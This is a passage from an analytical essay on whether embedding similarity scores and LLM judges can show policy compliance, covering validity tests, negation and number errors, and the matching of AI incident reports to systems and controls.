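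The embedding-based version also has problems when checks are repeated. When the department edits its policies, the nearest neighbours change, so an unresolved conflict can drop out of the report while a pair that was there all along appears for the first time. The number of reported problems may then stay level or rise even though the policies have improved, which could mislead a compliance manager who tracks it from quarter to quarter.

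However, retrieval isn't always the weak step. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) traced evidence through an automated fact-checker. When the evidence was easy to find, a single search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims, and the judge had all the evidence in 56 of the 62 errors. On AVeriTeC, a dataset where evidence was harder to find, the evidence was missing from the collection in 37 of the errors, present but not retrieved in 28, and fully retrieved in 20. Checking whether a policy contains a clause on quarterly reviews is probably closer to the easy case, and checking whether anything contradicts that clause is closer to the hard one.

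### How well LLMs judge the text they receive

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, gave LLMs both the rule and the text to judge, so no search was needed. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including some for hiring, and steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards breaching an article of the EU's AI Act. Three of six legal experts (a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Ten LLMs then scored the excerpts on the same scale.

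The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, with a kappa of 0.863. The worst, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. That figure isn't comparable with the kappas, so it doesn't show that the best LLM is more reliable than the experts. The kappas measure agreement with the median of three experts' scores, which reduces the effect of individual quirks. Two of the six experts were also consistently harsh or lenient, and without them the experts' agreement rises to 0.786.

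The experts' low agreement limits what the benchmark can establish. The three experts gave one credit-scoring excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so an LLM that answered 5 would count as exactly right, even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply.

Some of the LLMs were also too generous. o3 mini scored 54.2 per cent of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7 per cent below it. For an auditor, scores that are too high are more dangerous than scores that are too low. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its other results got worse. They describe the benchmark as a snapshot of September 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. A more lasting concern is that an LLM was instructed to write the violations, so they may be more clear-cut than the omissions in real documentation.

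Small models can do much worse. *ReCon* (2026) asked eight LLMs to act as lead auditor and decide whether policy evidence conformed to each of 93 information-security controls. The best, an IBM Granite model with 8 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Four models scored below 60. A company that keeps its policies off outside servers may be limited to models of roughly this size.

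A more awkward finding is that an LLM judge can be accurate without paying much attention to the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open models thousands of cases from 20 regulatory and policy domains. They then deleted the rule from the prompt, swapped it for a rule from another domain, or changed "must" to "must not", and left the case itself alone. The four general-purpose models were right 90 to 92 per cent of the time with the real rule. Deleting it changed only 5 to 8 per cent of their verdicts. (The fifth, a safety classifier that the team had adapted to the task, was right about half the time and answered "compliant" to almost everything.)

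The most likely explanation is that many of the cases make the verdict obvious without the rule. If a company sold its customers' medical records without telling them, a reader can guess the verdict without seeing the regulation. The models also saw only the first 300 characters of each rule, which may sometimes have left out the decisive words. On a set of contract questions, where the text and the rule were more closely matched, changing the rule altered about 32 per cent of the verdicts of the one model tested. Sadhu and colleagues therefore claim only that high accuracy doesn't show that LLMs use the rules, not that LLMs ignore them. Telling the models to quote the relevant clause before answering produced no significant improvement and made one of them slightly worse.

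This matters for access reviews because the details that determine whether evidence is sufficient are often arbitrary. An LLM can infer from general knowledge that reviewing access is good practice, but it can get the three-month interval only from the text of the control.

Even when a system includes retrieval, the LLM that judges a text may receive little of the law. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* describes an agent with an index of 847 chunks from thirteen legal instruments. The agent scores every text using the same summary instead of searching the index for provisions that bear on that text. The summary is made in advance from the three chunks closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" In a test of fifteen texts, the agent still separated all the conforming ones from the non-conforming ones. With so few texts and such generic context, that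 result may owe more to what the LLM learned in training than to the law in the index.

An audit team can use Sadhu and colleagues' method to test its own tool before relying on it. If the policy promises a quarterly review and the team changes the control to require a monthly one, the tool's verdict should change.

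## The view that similarity shows a shared subject, not a met requirement

On the most sceptical view, a high similarity score shows only that two texts are about the same thing. People who hold this view accept the use of embeddings for search, but they think no score, however high, can justify the inference from "this policy discusses access to the model" to "this policy requires what the control requires".

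The Art of Service, which sells framework mappings, gives one of the bluntest statements of this view in *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings*. The company says it took 72 pairs of frameworks off sale and reviewed the 23,003 mappings behind them. Reviewers compared each mapping with both sets of controls, then tried to refute those that survived. In all, they refuted 12,944 mappings, or 56 per cent. Some of these had been rated high confidence and had counted towards coverage that customers had paid for.

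The company's best example is "Access to cloud customer data", a criterion in C5, the German cloud-security standard. It requires a cloud provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data, but the old mappings linked it to access-restriction controls from eight frameworks. A provider could restrict access very well and still have no way to notify customers.

The Art of Service counts a mapping as correct only if an assessor would accept the evidence for one control as satisfying the other. The most common error, which accounted for 23 per cent of the corrections in one framework, was to confuse a control that requires a policy with one that requires the activity the policy describes. At the recruitment company, the evidence for the first would be an approved document, and the evidence for the second would be a record of the accounts that lost their access. Both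 controls concern access reviews, but the evidence for one cannot replace the evidence for the other.

This is a vendor's account of its own data, on a page that promotes the replacement product. The company doesn't say who judged the mappings or how often two judges agreed, and a review designed to refute mappings will refute more of them than a neutral one would. It describes the original method only as "one automated path", which may not have used embeddings. So 56 per cent is not an error rate for embedding similarity. The C5 example is more useful than the percentage because anyone can check it by reading the criterion.

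### Which requirement satisfies which

The Art of Service also suggests that buyers detect mappings based on resemblance by asking for the coverage figure in both directions. It puts coverage from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into SP 800-53 at 4.3 per cent, and from SP 800-53 into the GDPR at 35 per cent. The company argues that "no symmetric similarity score can produce that". Cosine similarity is symmetric, since $\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \cos(\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{a})$ for any two embeddings.

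But the argument fails for coverage figures because the two percentages have different denominators. The GDPR has 99 articles, and SP 800-53 has 1,007 controls on the count that Saha and Shukla used. Suppose a tool matches 35 of the articles to 43 of the controls using only cosines and a threshold. It would report that 35 per cent of the GDPR has a match in SP 800-53, and that 4.3 per cent of SP 800-53 has a match in the GDPR. The company may count its requirements differently, but a gap of this size can arise without anyone judging direction. The company explains the lower figure by saying that little in SP 800-53 produces evidence about consent or the lawful basis for using data, but that would explain poor coverage of the GDPR, not of SP 800-53.

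The symmetry argument works for a single pair of requirements, such as a quarterly review with a report to the board and a quarterly review alone. Meeting the first means meeting the second, but not vice versa. A rule based on cosine similarity alone must give the same answer in both directions, so it gets one of them wrong.

NIST avoids the problem by having people record a relation instead of a degree of closeness. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan) gives NIST's guidance on such mappings, and NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists the five relations available in "set theory relationship mapping." The table below applies them to the access-review control, using invented requirements.

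| The access-review control is... | Other requirement | Does meeting the control satisfy the other? | Does meeting the other satisfy the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to | The same quarterly review, in different words | Yes | Yes |
| a subset of | The quarterly review plus a report to the board | No | Yes |
| a superset of | The same review, once a year | Yes | No |
| intersecting with | A yearly review of the model and the payroll system | No | No |
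| not related to | A yearly test of the backups | No | No |

The label matters even when the wording is almost identical. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) compares NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with the organisation's own catalogue of controls. One NIST item is to have effective policies and practices for managing AI risks. A control in the catalogue repeats this nearly word for word but extends it to "autonomous technologies", so the mapping labels the NIST item a subset and gives the relationship a strength of 10. Another NIST item has the label "equal", also with a strength of 10. A similarity score might be able to replace the strength column, but someone would still have to label the relation.

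### What would make the score a measurement

Psychologists faced a version of this problem before embeddings existed, because they cannot measure anxiety directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the evidence a tester needs instead. In its example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim that the test predicts sweating. But if the tester claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it may measure academic ambition. The tester then needs more evidence, such as agreement with friends' ratings of tenseness and almost no correlation with career aims.

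Anyone who compares a similarity score to a thermometer also has to show that the score measures what they claim. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, a rising column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat. People came to trust it because it roughly tracked what felt hot, different observers got the same reading, and the readings revealed regularities such as stable melting points. Eventually a theory of heat explained why it worked. A similarity score is already repeatable, but its users still have to establish the rest.

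Computer scientists often don't check whether a measure is valid. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that US healthcare organisations use to choose patients for extra support. The models treat the cost of a patient's past care as a sign of need. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had unequal access to care, and only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. Cost was attractive because it was already in the records, much as a policy's text is already in a compliance tool. Tests of AI often lack evidence of validity too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4 per cent came with evidence of construct validity.

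Psychologists don't always meet the standard of construct validity either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Critics who hold compliance tools to this standard are asking a lot. But Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a tool's builders can make progress without settling everything, starting with four kinds of evidence.

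**Content validity** is how fully a measure covers what it is supposed to measure. The access-review control has a reviewer, a three-month interval, a scope and a duty to remove rights, and an assessor would check each one. A cosine combines the whole text into one number, so leaving out the duty to remove rights may lower a policy's score by a few hundredths, while covering every part in unfamiliar language may lower it more.

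**Convergent validity** requires agreement with an independent measure of the same thing. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. Similar scores from two embedding models are therefore weak evidence of validity, because both scores could be wrong in the same way. Agreement with experts who have read the policy would be much stronger evidence, provided the experts judge whether the policy meets the requirement. In the check by Carvão and colleagues, the labels concerned which goal a law served, so the agreement supports a claim about subject matter.

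Critics are mainly concerned with **discriminant validity**. Campbell and Fiske note that a test can fail because it correlates too strongly with something it should differ from. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness. These results gave little reason to believe in a separate social intelligence. A compliance score would fail in the same way if it tracked the subject of a text regardless of whether the text met the requirement.

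Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why this is likely. Imagine that an embedding divides neatly into one part for what a text requires and another for everything else, mainly its topic. In the simplest case, the requirement parts of both texts have length $r$ and the topic parts have length $t$. The similarity score is then a weighted average of $s_r$, the cosine between the two requirement parts, and $s_t$, the cosine between the two topic parts:

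$$\text{score} = \frac{r^2 s_r + t^2 s_t}{r^2 + t^2}$$

Suppose the embeddings of a policy and a control have the same topic part, of length 3, and each has a requirement part of length 1. If the two texts require the same thing, the cosine is (1 + 9)/10 = 1. If their requirements are unrelated, it is (0 + 9)/10 = 0.9. If they require opposite things, it is (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, which would still pass the 0.75 threshold in *Policy Central*. These lengths are invented, and real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but whenever topic makes up most of the embedding, it also determines most of the score.

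Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose text-based measures of social concepts such as bias. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, although 11 offered partial evidence. Li and colleagues also tested their own embedding-based score for detecting gratitude in online comments. Measures of topic alone could account for about 78 per cent of the variation in the score. Yet adding the score to the measures of topic and style improved the prediction of human labels from 0.966 to 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can therefore mostly reflect topic and still contain other information. The two are hard to separate, because the topic measure was built from word counts, and a word like "thanks" counts towards the topic while also expressing gratitude. In an access policy, "quarterly" could likewise count towards the topic while also stating part of the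 requirement.

**Criterion validity** depends on an outcome outside the test. For the access-review control, that outcome could be whether the accounts marked for removal had lost access by the end of the year. A score could predict this without measuring compliance, perhaps because well-organised companies write thorough policies and also do the reviews. An auditor could then reasonably use the score to decide which company to visit first. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks but is interested only in what the result predicts.

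### Five tests of a mapping tool

Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, adapted ideas from psychological testing into a practical check for control mappings. Voicu tested an LLM rather than an embedding model. The LLM had to classify 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, by their role in managing risk. A control might deal directly with losses, keep other controls working or support decisions.

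| Test | What Voicu compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The LLM's labels with a human expert's | Kappa of 0.847 |
| Consistency | The labels with 82 rules about valid categories | No violations |
| Convergent validity | The labels with a route through published mappings | 7 of 11 agreed (kappa of 0.463) |
| Adversarial discrimination | Controls with similar wording but different roles | 3 of 8 pairs told apart |
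| Stability | Labels before and after a paraphrase | 79 per cent unchanged |

The first two results would reassure most buyers. In the fourth, the LLM often could not distinguish a control that assesses a threat from one that resists it, since both kinds mention threats and AI models. In Voicu's example, a control calls for policies on training pipeline security. A classifier that reacts to that phrase will label the control as prevention, although its role is governance. The Art of Service found the same confusion between a policy and the activity it describes.

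The figures are rough because they come from only 20 controls, one expert and eight adversarial pairs. Voicu reports a combined agreement of 0.924, but three of the four raters were runs of the same LLM, so that figure partly measures the LLM's consistency across runs. Voicu acknowledges that the four disagreements with published mappings may be due to errors in the mappings. None of this establishes how an embedding model would perform. However, the adversarial test is easy to adapt by changing a text's meaning while keeping its wording nearly the same, then checking whether the similarity score falls.

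### Negation, obligation and numbers

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested ten embedding models using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Cao used software to negate the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Where people had rated the original pair as very dissimilar, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in the pair in 99.27 per cent of cases.

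That figure is not as bad as it sounds, because a sentence and its negation do have more in common than two sentences on different topics, and a search tool should probably rank them that way. The results for pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent are more troubling. The models placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase in 77.25 per cent of cases, but in most of the others they placed it closer to a sentence with the opposite meaning.

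*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The system raised no alarms for 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of the original. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The system also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so its threshold was too low to separate the two groups. But even the best threshold, chosen after seeing which rewrites were faithful, would have reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

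The next table shows the chance that the system would rate an altered instruction as further from the original than a faithful rewrite. A useful check would score close to 1.

| Change to the instruction | First set of texts | Second set, written separately |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Weakening "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |

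In the first set, every instruction that no longer had its "must" scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. This is because weakening an obligation changes one word, while rephrasing a sentence changes most of its words. In standards, "shall" and "must" usually mark a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Frias did not test "shall" against "may", but swapping them also changes only one word, so a similar result seems likely.

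Embeddings often contain information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity dilutes, so critics go too far if they conclude that embeddings can't represent it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest set-ups ranked them correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time, though the deployed model remained near chance. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that several image-and-text models mixed up captions with and without "not", but a text-only sentence encoder separated them clearly. Cao also improved the models' handling of negation just by giving more weight to some of the numbers in each embedding.

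Using that information in a real system is harder. Frias replaced the deployed model with the one that did best in the controlled comparison, and the check still did no better than guessing. A formula that accounted for shared wording reached 0.750 on the first of the two sets of texts in the table, but only 0.533 on the second. These experiments are small, with ten pairs per condition and one person assigning the labels, and most of the evidence about deployment comes from one system. They are still a good reason to test any repair on documents that its builders didn't write.

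Numbers are a harder problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gave an investor a 20 per cent stake and the wrong one a 5 per cent stake. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy varied with the number format, averaging 62 per cent on numbers such as 0.8, where the best model reached 74 per cent, but only 50 per cent on four-digit numbers.

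Deng and colleagues left out questions about dates and times, but Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, included seconds along with metres, kilograms and litres. They gave 24 models short phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether similarity fell as the physical difference grew. Given one quantity and two others, the models identified the nearer of the two 68 per cent of the time, and the best model did so 75 per cent of the time. Larger models were not clearly better. Two widely used models scored 2.5 seconds as more similar to 7.5 seconds than to 3 seconds, apparently because of the shared ".5". For most models, similarity followed shared characters more closely than it followed size.

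A deadline of 72 hours is the same as a deadline of three days, and very different from one of 72 days. Opitz and Michail's results suggest that cosine similarity doesn't reliably reflect either fact, since the models also struggled with unit conversions and with numbers written as words. Giving more weight to the useful parts of the embedding, which had helped with negation, brought only a small improvement. Special training may help more. In *TabEmbed* (2026), a model trained on tables responded to limits such as "greater than 500" much better than a standard Qwen3 embedding model, whose scores often had almost no relation to whether a value met the limit.

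Texts that contradict each other often have similar embeddings, so developers can use similarity to look for contradictions. *CLASH* (2026) does this for collections of policies. It takes 1,755 clauses, finds the 25 nearest neighbours of each, and keeps about 31,000 of the 1.5 million possible pairs as candidates for further ranking and screening by an LLM. A coverage dashboard would count the same similarity as evidence that the company complies.

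### When similarity predicts something outside the text

Defenders of similarity scores can reasonably cite research in psychology, where Hommel and Arslan, and separately Wulff and Mata, have used embeddings of questionnaire items to predict how people's answers to those items correlate. If "I worry about many things" and "I get stressed easily" have similar embeddings, people who agree with one tend to agree with the other. So similarity between two texts can contain information about how people behave, even though the model has processed only the texts.

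Researchers can test this idea against answers from large numbers of people, collected independently of the embeddings. They can predict the correlation between two items the model has never processed, then compare the prediction with the answers. This would also show whether the model ignores negation, because people who agree with "I worry a lot" should tend to disagree with "I rarely worry", even though the two items share a subject.

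For framework mapping, the counterpart would be audit results from many companies tested against both standards. If companies that pass one control usually pass another, and similarity predicts which pairs of controls show this pattern, the score has some criterion validity. Such data would be hard to assemble because audit files are usually confidential. The analysis would also have to allow for well-run companies passing nearly everything. Campbell and Fiske describe an old example of this kind of effect, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices correlated at 0.63, presumably because a good general impression raised both.

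A correlation between companies' results on two requirements would still not show whether passing one means passing the other. Suppose 120 of 200 companies pass a requirement for quarterly access reviews, and 40 of those 120, but no others, also pass a requirement to report the results to the board. Every company that passes the reporting requirement then passes the review requirement, but only a third of those that pass the review requirement pass the reporting one. The correlation, like a cosine, is a single number that is the same in both directions. This matters little in personality research, where researchers want to predict the correlation itself, but an auditor who wants to reuse evidence needs the two proportions separately.

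To validate scores for companies' own policies, researchers could record the scores at the start of the year and inspect the companies' access logs at the end. They could then check how often companies that scored around 0.82 had removed the accounts they marked for removal, and whether the score predicted this better than simply checking whether the policy mentioned access.

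## Matching AI incidents to systems and controls

Incident databases record what happened once a system was in use, so they seem like a good source of the outside evidence that similarity scores lack. Compliance teams would like to know which past incidents involved systems like their own, and which control should have prevented each one. Incident reports are harder to match to controls than policies are, because they describe what went wrong, while policies and controls both describe what people should do.

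Suppose a newspaper reports that someone stole 12,000 CVs through a recruitment company's screening model. The relevant control requires the company to review access every quarter, and the company's inventory of AI systems describes the model's purpose as "ranks job applications for recruiters". A tool can compute the cosine similarity between any two of these texts, but the score will partly reflect differences in how news reports, controls and inventory entries are written. The news report may also not mention access reviews, even if a missed review made the theft possible.

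### Which incident a report describes

The easiest task is to match two accounts of the same event. The AI Incident Database groups news reports by the event they cover, and editors assign each new report to a group. In one incident, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline has 54 workers treated and another has 24 sent to hospital, but an editor can still match the reports because few other events involve Amazon, a robot and bear repellent.

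*Automating AI Failure Tracking* treats the editors' task as a ranking problem, in which software orders the recorded incidents by similarity to the new report. The data came from an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, of which 475 formed the test set. The table shows how often the right incident was among the top three.

| Method | Right incident in the top three |
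|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 58.4% |
| Shared words, with machine-written queries added | 70.4% |
| Two cross-encoders, which process both texts together | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three embedding models | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The embedding models had an advantage over BM25 because the researchers had trained them further on reports from the same database. There were nearly five reports per incident, so the models had probably been trained on other reports about many of the test incidents. The cross-encoders had the same extra training and still did badly. Cross-encoders usually rank texts more accurately than embedding models, so the set-up may partly explain the gap.

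The best model put the right incident in the top three 77.2 per cent of the time with titles alone, and 98.2 per cent of the time when it also had full descriptions. Titles often leave out the place, date or company that identifies an event. Descriptions below the median length gave slightly better results than longer ones.

The database's editors had a similar tool by 2022. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, report that it matched about 94 per cent of reports to the right incident in testing, though it did worse on short texts. The tool represents each incident by the average of its reports' embeddings. Its builders suspected that incidents with few reports were less likely to get high scores. If so, the score would depend partly on how much press coverage an event had received.

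Every test report in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* belonged to an incident already in the database. In practice, an editor must first decide whether a report describes a new event, and a similarity ranking can't settle that because it always puts some incident first. *RiskNet* addresses this harder problem by using embeddings to collect candidates and a trained classifier to decide whether two reports cover the same event. The classifier compares details such as the main actor, the AI system and the type of harm, partly with further embeddings. It found 82 per cent of the true matches, but only about half of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct. That is better than it sounds, because the test pairs included many lookalikes and the figures imply that only about 4 per cent of the pairs were true matches.

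Even occasional matching mistakes can accumulate when software groups the reports. If report A matches B, and B matches C, a simple program will put all three in one incident. In an early experiment, the *RiskNet* team did this and got a single "incident" containing more than 260,000 reports. The team then required each new report to match every report already in a group. This worked much better, but it split some incidents, dividing 351 real ones into 476 groups. A regulator who counted the groups would overestimate the number of incidents by 36 per cent.

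### Which control failed

Researchers can measure all these errors because they can check whether two reports describe the same event. For example, the date and place are usually enough to show whether two reports are about the same can of bear repellent. Checking whether a control failed is harder, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

Suppose the thief who stole the CVs had tricked a recruiter into revealing a password. The recruiter needed access to the model, so the latest quarterly review had rightly left the account open. Another control requires a second sign-in check, such as a code sent to a phone, but someone had switched that check off in May. The newspaper story is mostly about who could get into the model and whether the company kept track of them. The scores below are invented.

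| Control | Invented similarity to the story | What the company's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Review access every quarter | 0.81 | Four reviews, all on time, with unneeded accounts removed |
| Require a second sign-in check | 0.64 | Switched off since May |
| Test backups every year | 0.33 | Tested in March |

With a threshold of 0.75, a tool would link the theft to the access review, which was in place and working, and miss the control that had failed. A better embedding model might rank the two controls differently, but its only input would still be the story, and the journalist hadn't seen the company's records. An incident can also happen when every control works, since controls reduce risk without eliminating it.

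Experts disagree even when classifying an incident's risk and severity, which is easier than matching it to a system or control. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents from their reports. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.56 for the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of the harm. MIT attributes the disagreement partly to incomplete reports. Four of the eight LLMs tested agreed with the reviewers' final risk levels less than chance would predict. Better instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human level, but the team developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents.

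A system's risk level depends largely on its purpose, which a news story may well mention. To decide whether a control failed, a reviewer also needs to know whether the company had the control, who operated it, and what happened on the day of the incident.

### Matching systems by their purpose

Trustible, which sells AI governance software, avoids the question of controls and asks which past incidents involved systems with a similar purpose. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe the method on the AI Incident Database's blog. (Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database, though the database states that it takes no payment for blog posts.)

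Matching incidents to systems by product or vendor name, the obvious alternative, can return irrelevant incidents and miss useful ones. A widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications, and a company can also learn from an incident that involved a different model. If a rival's hiring tool rejects older applicants, the recruitment company should probably hear about it, whoever built the tool.

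Trustible therefore has an LLM rewrite both texts before comparing them. The LLM turns the incident report into a plausible statement of intended use, such as someone might have written before the system went live. It also writes a similar statement from the company's inventory, leaving out the details of data handling, controls and review status. The software then embeds both statements and computes their similarity. The story about the rival might become "ranks job applicants for interview", which is very close to the recruitment company's own entry.

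The idea comes from a search technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings. An LLM writes a plausible answer to the user's question, and the software searches for texts that resemble this answer, because answers tend to resemble one another more than they resemble questions. Trustible's version sensibly addresses the mismatch between failures and purposes. It also lets companies keep much of their documentation confidential, since the comparison uses only what they choose to put in the inventory.

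However, the rewriting discards information. A story about age discrimination and a story about stolen CVs could both become "ranks job applicants for interview" and would then match the recruitment company's system equally well. The rewriting also removes any description of the company's controls, so the score can't reflect whether a control exists. A match gives the company a reason to investigate whether the same thing could happen to it.

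Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the database favours events that attracted attention from the media or academics, so a system with no matching incident may still be risky. They also acknowledge that the LLM may misrepresent a system's purpose, which incident reports often leave out. In an earlier project, people worked out the systems' goals by hand, which Kornilova and colleagues describe as slow and speculative. Using an LLM is faster but still involves guesswork.

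Trustible gives no figure for how often the matches are correct or useful, and a search found none published elsewhere. It could measure this by having risk managers judge a sample of matches, along with some incidents the tool ranked low. Without such a test, the method is a promising way to find incidents worth reading about, but nobody outside the company can tell how many relevant ones it misses.

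Other tools use past incidents to suggest risks for a new system. *RiskLens* (2026) compares structured descriptions of incidents and products. *RiskRAG* (2025) uses a description of a model to retrieve text from similar incidents and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Only 14 per cent of the model cards collected for RiskRAG had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of another card's. RiskRAG's developers removed the duplicates, but copied text may reveal little about the model it is attached to.

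### When the public record is silent

In a larger study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to judge compliance directly from incident reports. They examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database against provisions of the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the GDPR. They report that 77.1 per cent were "non-compliant" with Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

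The study's software searched the incident reports for keywords, rather than using embeddings, and combined the results with the database's own fields, such as how the problem came to light. For Article 72, it looked for words about monitoring and for signs that monitoring had detected the incident. An incident with no such evidence could therefore count as non-compliant even if the company had monitored the system every day but no journalist had mentioned the monitoring.

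Mumtaz and colleagues treated the GDPR differently from Article 72, labelling 92.2 per cent of the 219 incidents to which they thought it applied "insufficient evidence". That label is more defensible when a record lacks the relevant information, and using it for Article 72 would have made the headline figure much smaller. The sample also starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so a company could count as non-compliant with a law that didn't yet exist.

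A lack of public evidence is an even weaker sign of non-compliance when companies perform a duty out of public view. The study found no evidence of reporting for 82.9 per cent of the incidents covered by Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. But providers send those reports to the authorities rather than publishing them, so an incident could be reported on time and still be counted in the 82.9 per cent. Likewise, Mumtaz and colleagues list data-protection impact assessments as "absent" in 99.6 per cent of cases, though the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish them.

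How much silence proves depends on how likely the evidence was to appear if it existed. Let $p$ be the chance that a company monitors its system, before anyone reads the report, and let $v$ be the chance that the report would mention the monitoring if it existed. If the report doesn't mention it, and reports never invent monitoring, the chance that the company monitors its system becomes:

$$\frac{p(1-v)}{p(1-v) + (1-p)}$$

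Suppose half of all companies monitor their systems, and news reports mention it in only 10 per cent of the cases where it happens. If a report doesn't mention monitoring, the chance that the company monitors its systems falls only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. An auditor who searches the company's own logs might have a 95 per cent chance of finding monitoring that exists. If that search finds nothing, the chance falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. A finding of "no monitoring" therefore needs something like the log search, while a news report that doesn't mention monitoring supports only "no public evidence of monitoring".

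In the study by Mumtaz and colleagues, only 24 of the 480 companies' incidents came to light through internal monitoring. Of those, 87.5 per cent were at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. They conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance. But the compliance label already took into account how an incident came to light, which favoured incidents caught by monitoring. They warn that the group is small and that well-run companies may be more likely to monitor. They also acknowledge that the database probably omits many problems that companies caught and fixed before anyone outside noticed, which is where successful monitoring would show up. Nobody has yet compared their automated labels with expert judgements.

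Missing evidence is more informative when researchers can read the document where it should appear. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose important risks in public filings. The team compared 1,901 incidents with the filings made before and after each one, and found that in half the cases the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident.

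The team matched incidents to relevant passages by risk type rather than by text similarity. A warning written before an incident can name only a kind of harm, so its wording may have little in common with a report of the event. LLMs assigned each incident and each passage to one of 24 risk types, and the team checked whether the types matched. In 89 of 94 sampled matches, the passage described the harm that had occurred, according to two Claude models, one of which had assigned the original labels. The sample contained only incidents that the team had counted as disclosed, so it can't show how many warnings the LLMs overlooked.

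Even a correct match could rest on a very general warning. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure also depended on how broad the categories were. It was 50 per cent with 24 risk types, 42 per cent with seven broader ones, and 26 per cent when a warning about any AI harm was enough.

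The bear repellent incident counts as having no disclosure because Amazon's annual filings before and after it mentioned no harm from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues treat such cases as missing disclosures, not as violations of the law, since a company may reasonably judge a risk too small to matter to investors. The filings also can't show whether Amazon had adequate safety controls for its warehouse robots. Checking that would require inspecting the warehouse and its maintenance records.

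## How the geometry of the embedding space shapes the score

Part of any similarity score comes from the embedding model and doesn't depend on what the two texts are about. Suppose the recruitment company's policy scores 0.82 against the access-review control. That is far above the background if unrelated texts usually score about 0 with that model, but barely above it if they usually score 0.75. An auditor whose dashboard shows only the 0.82 can't tell which is the case.

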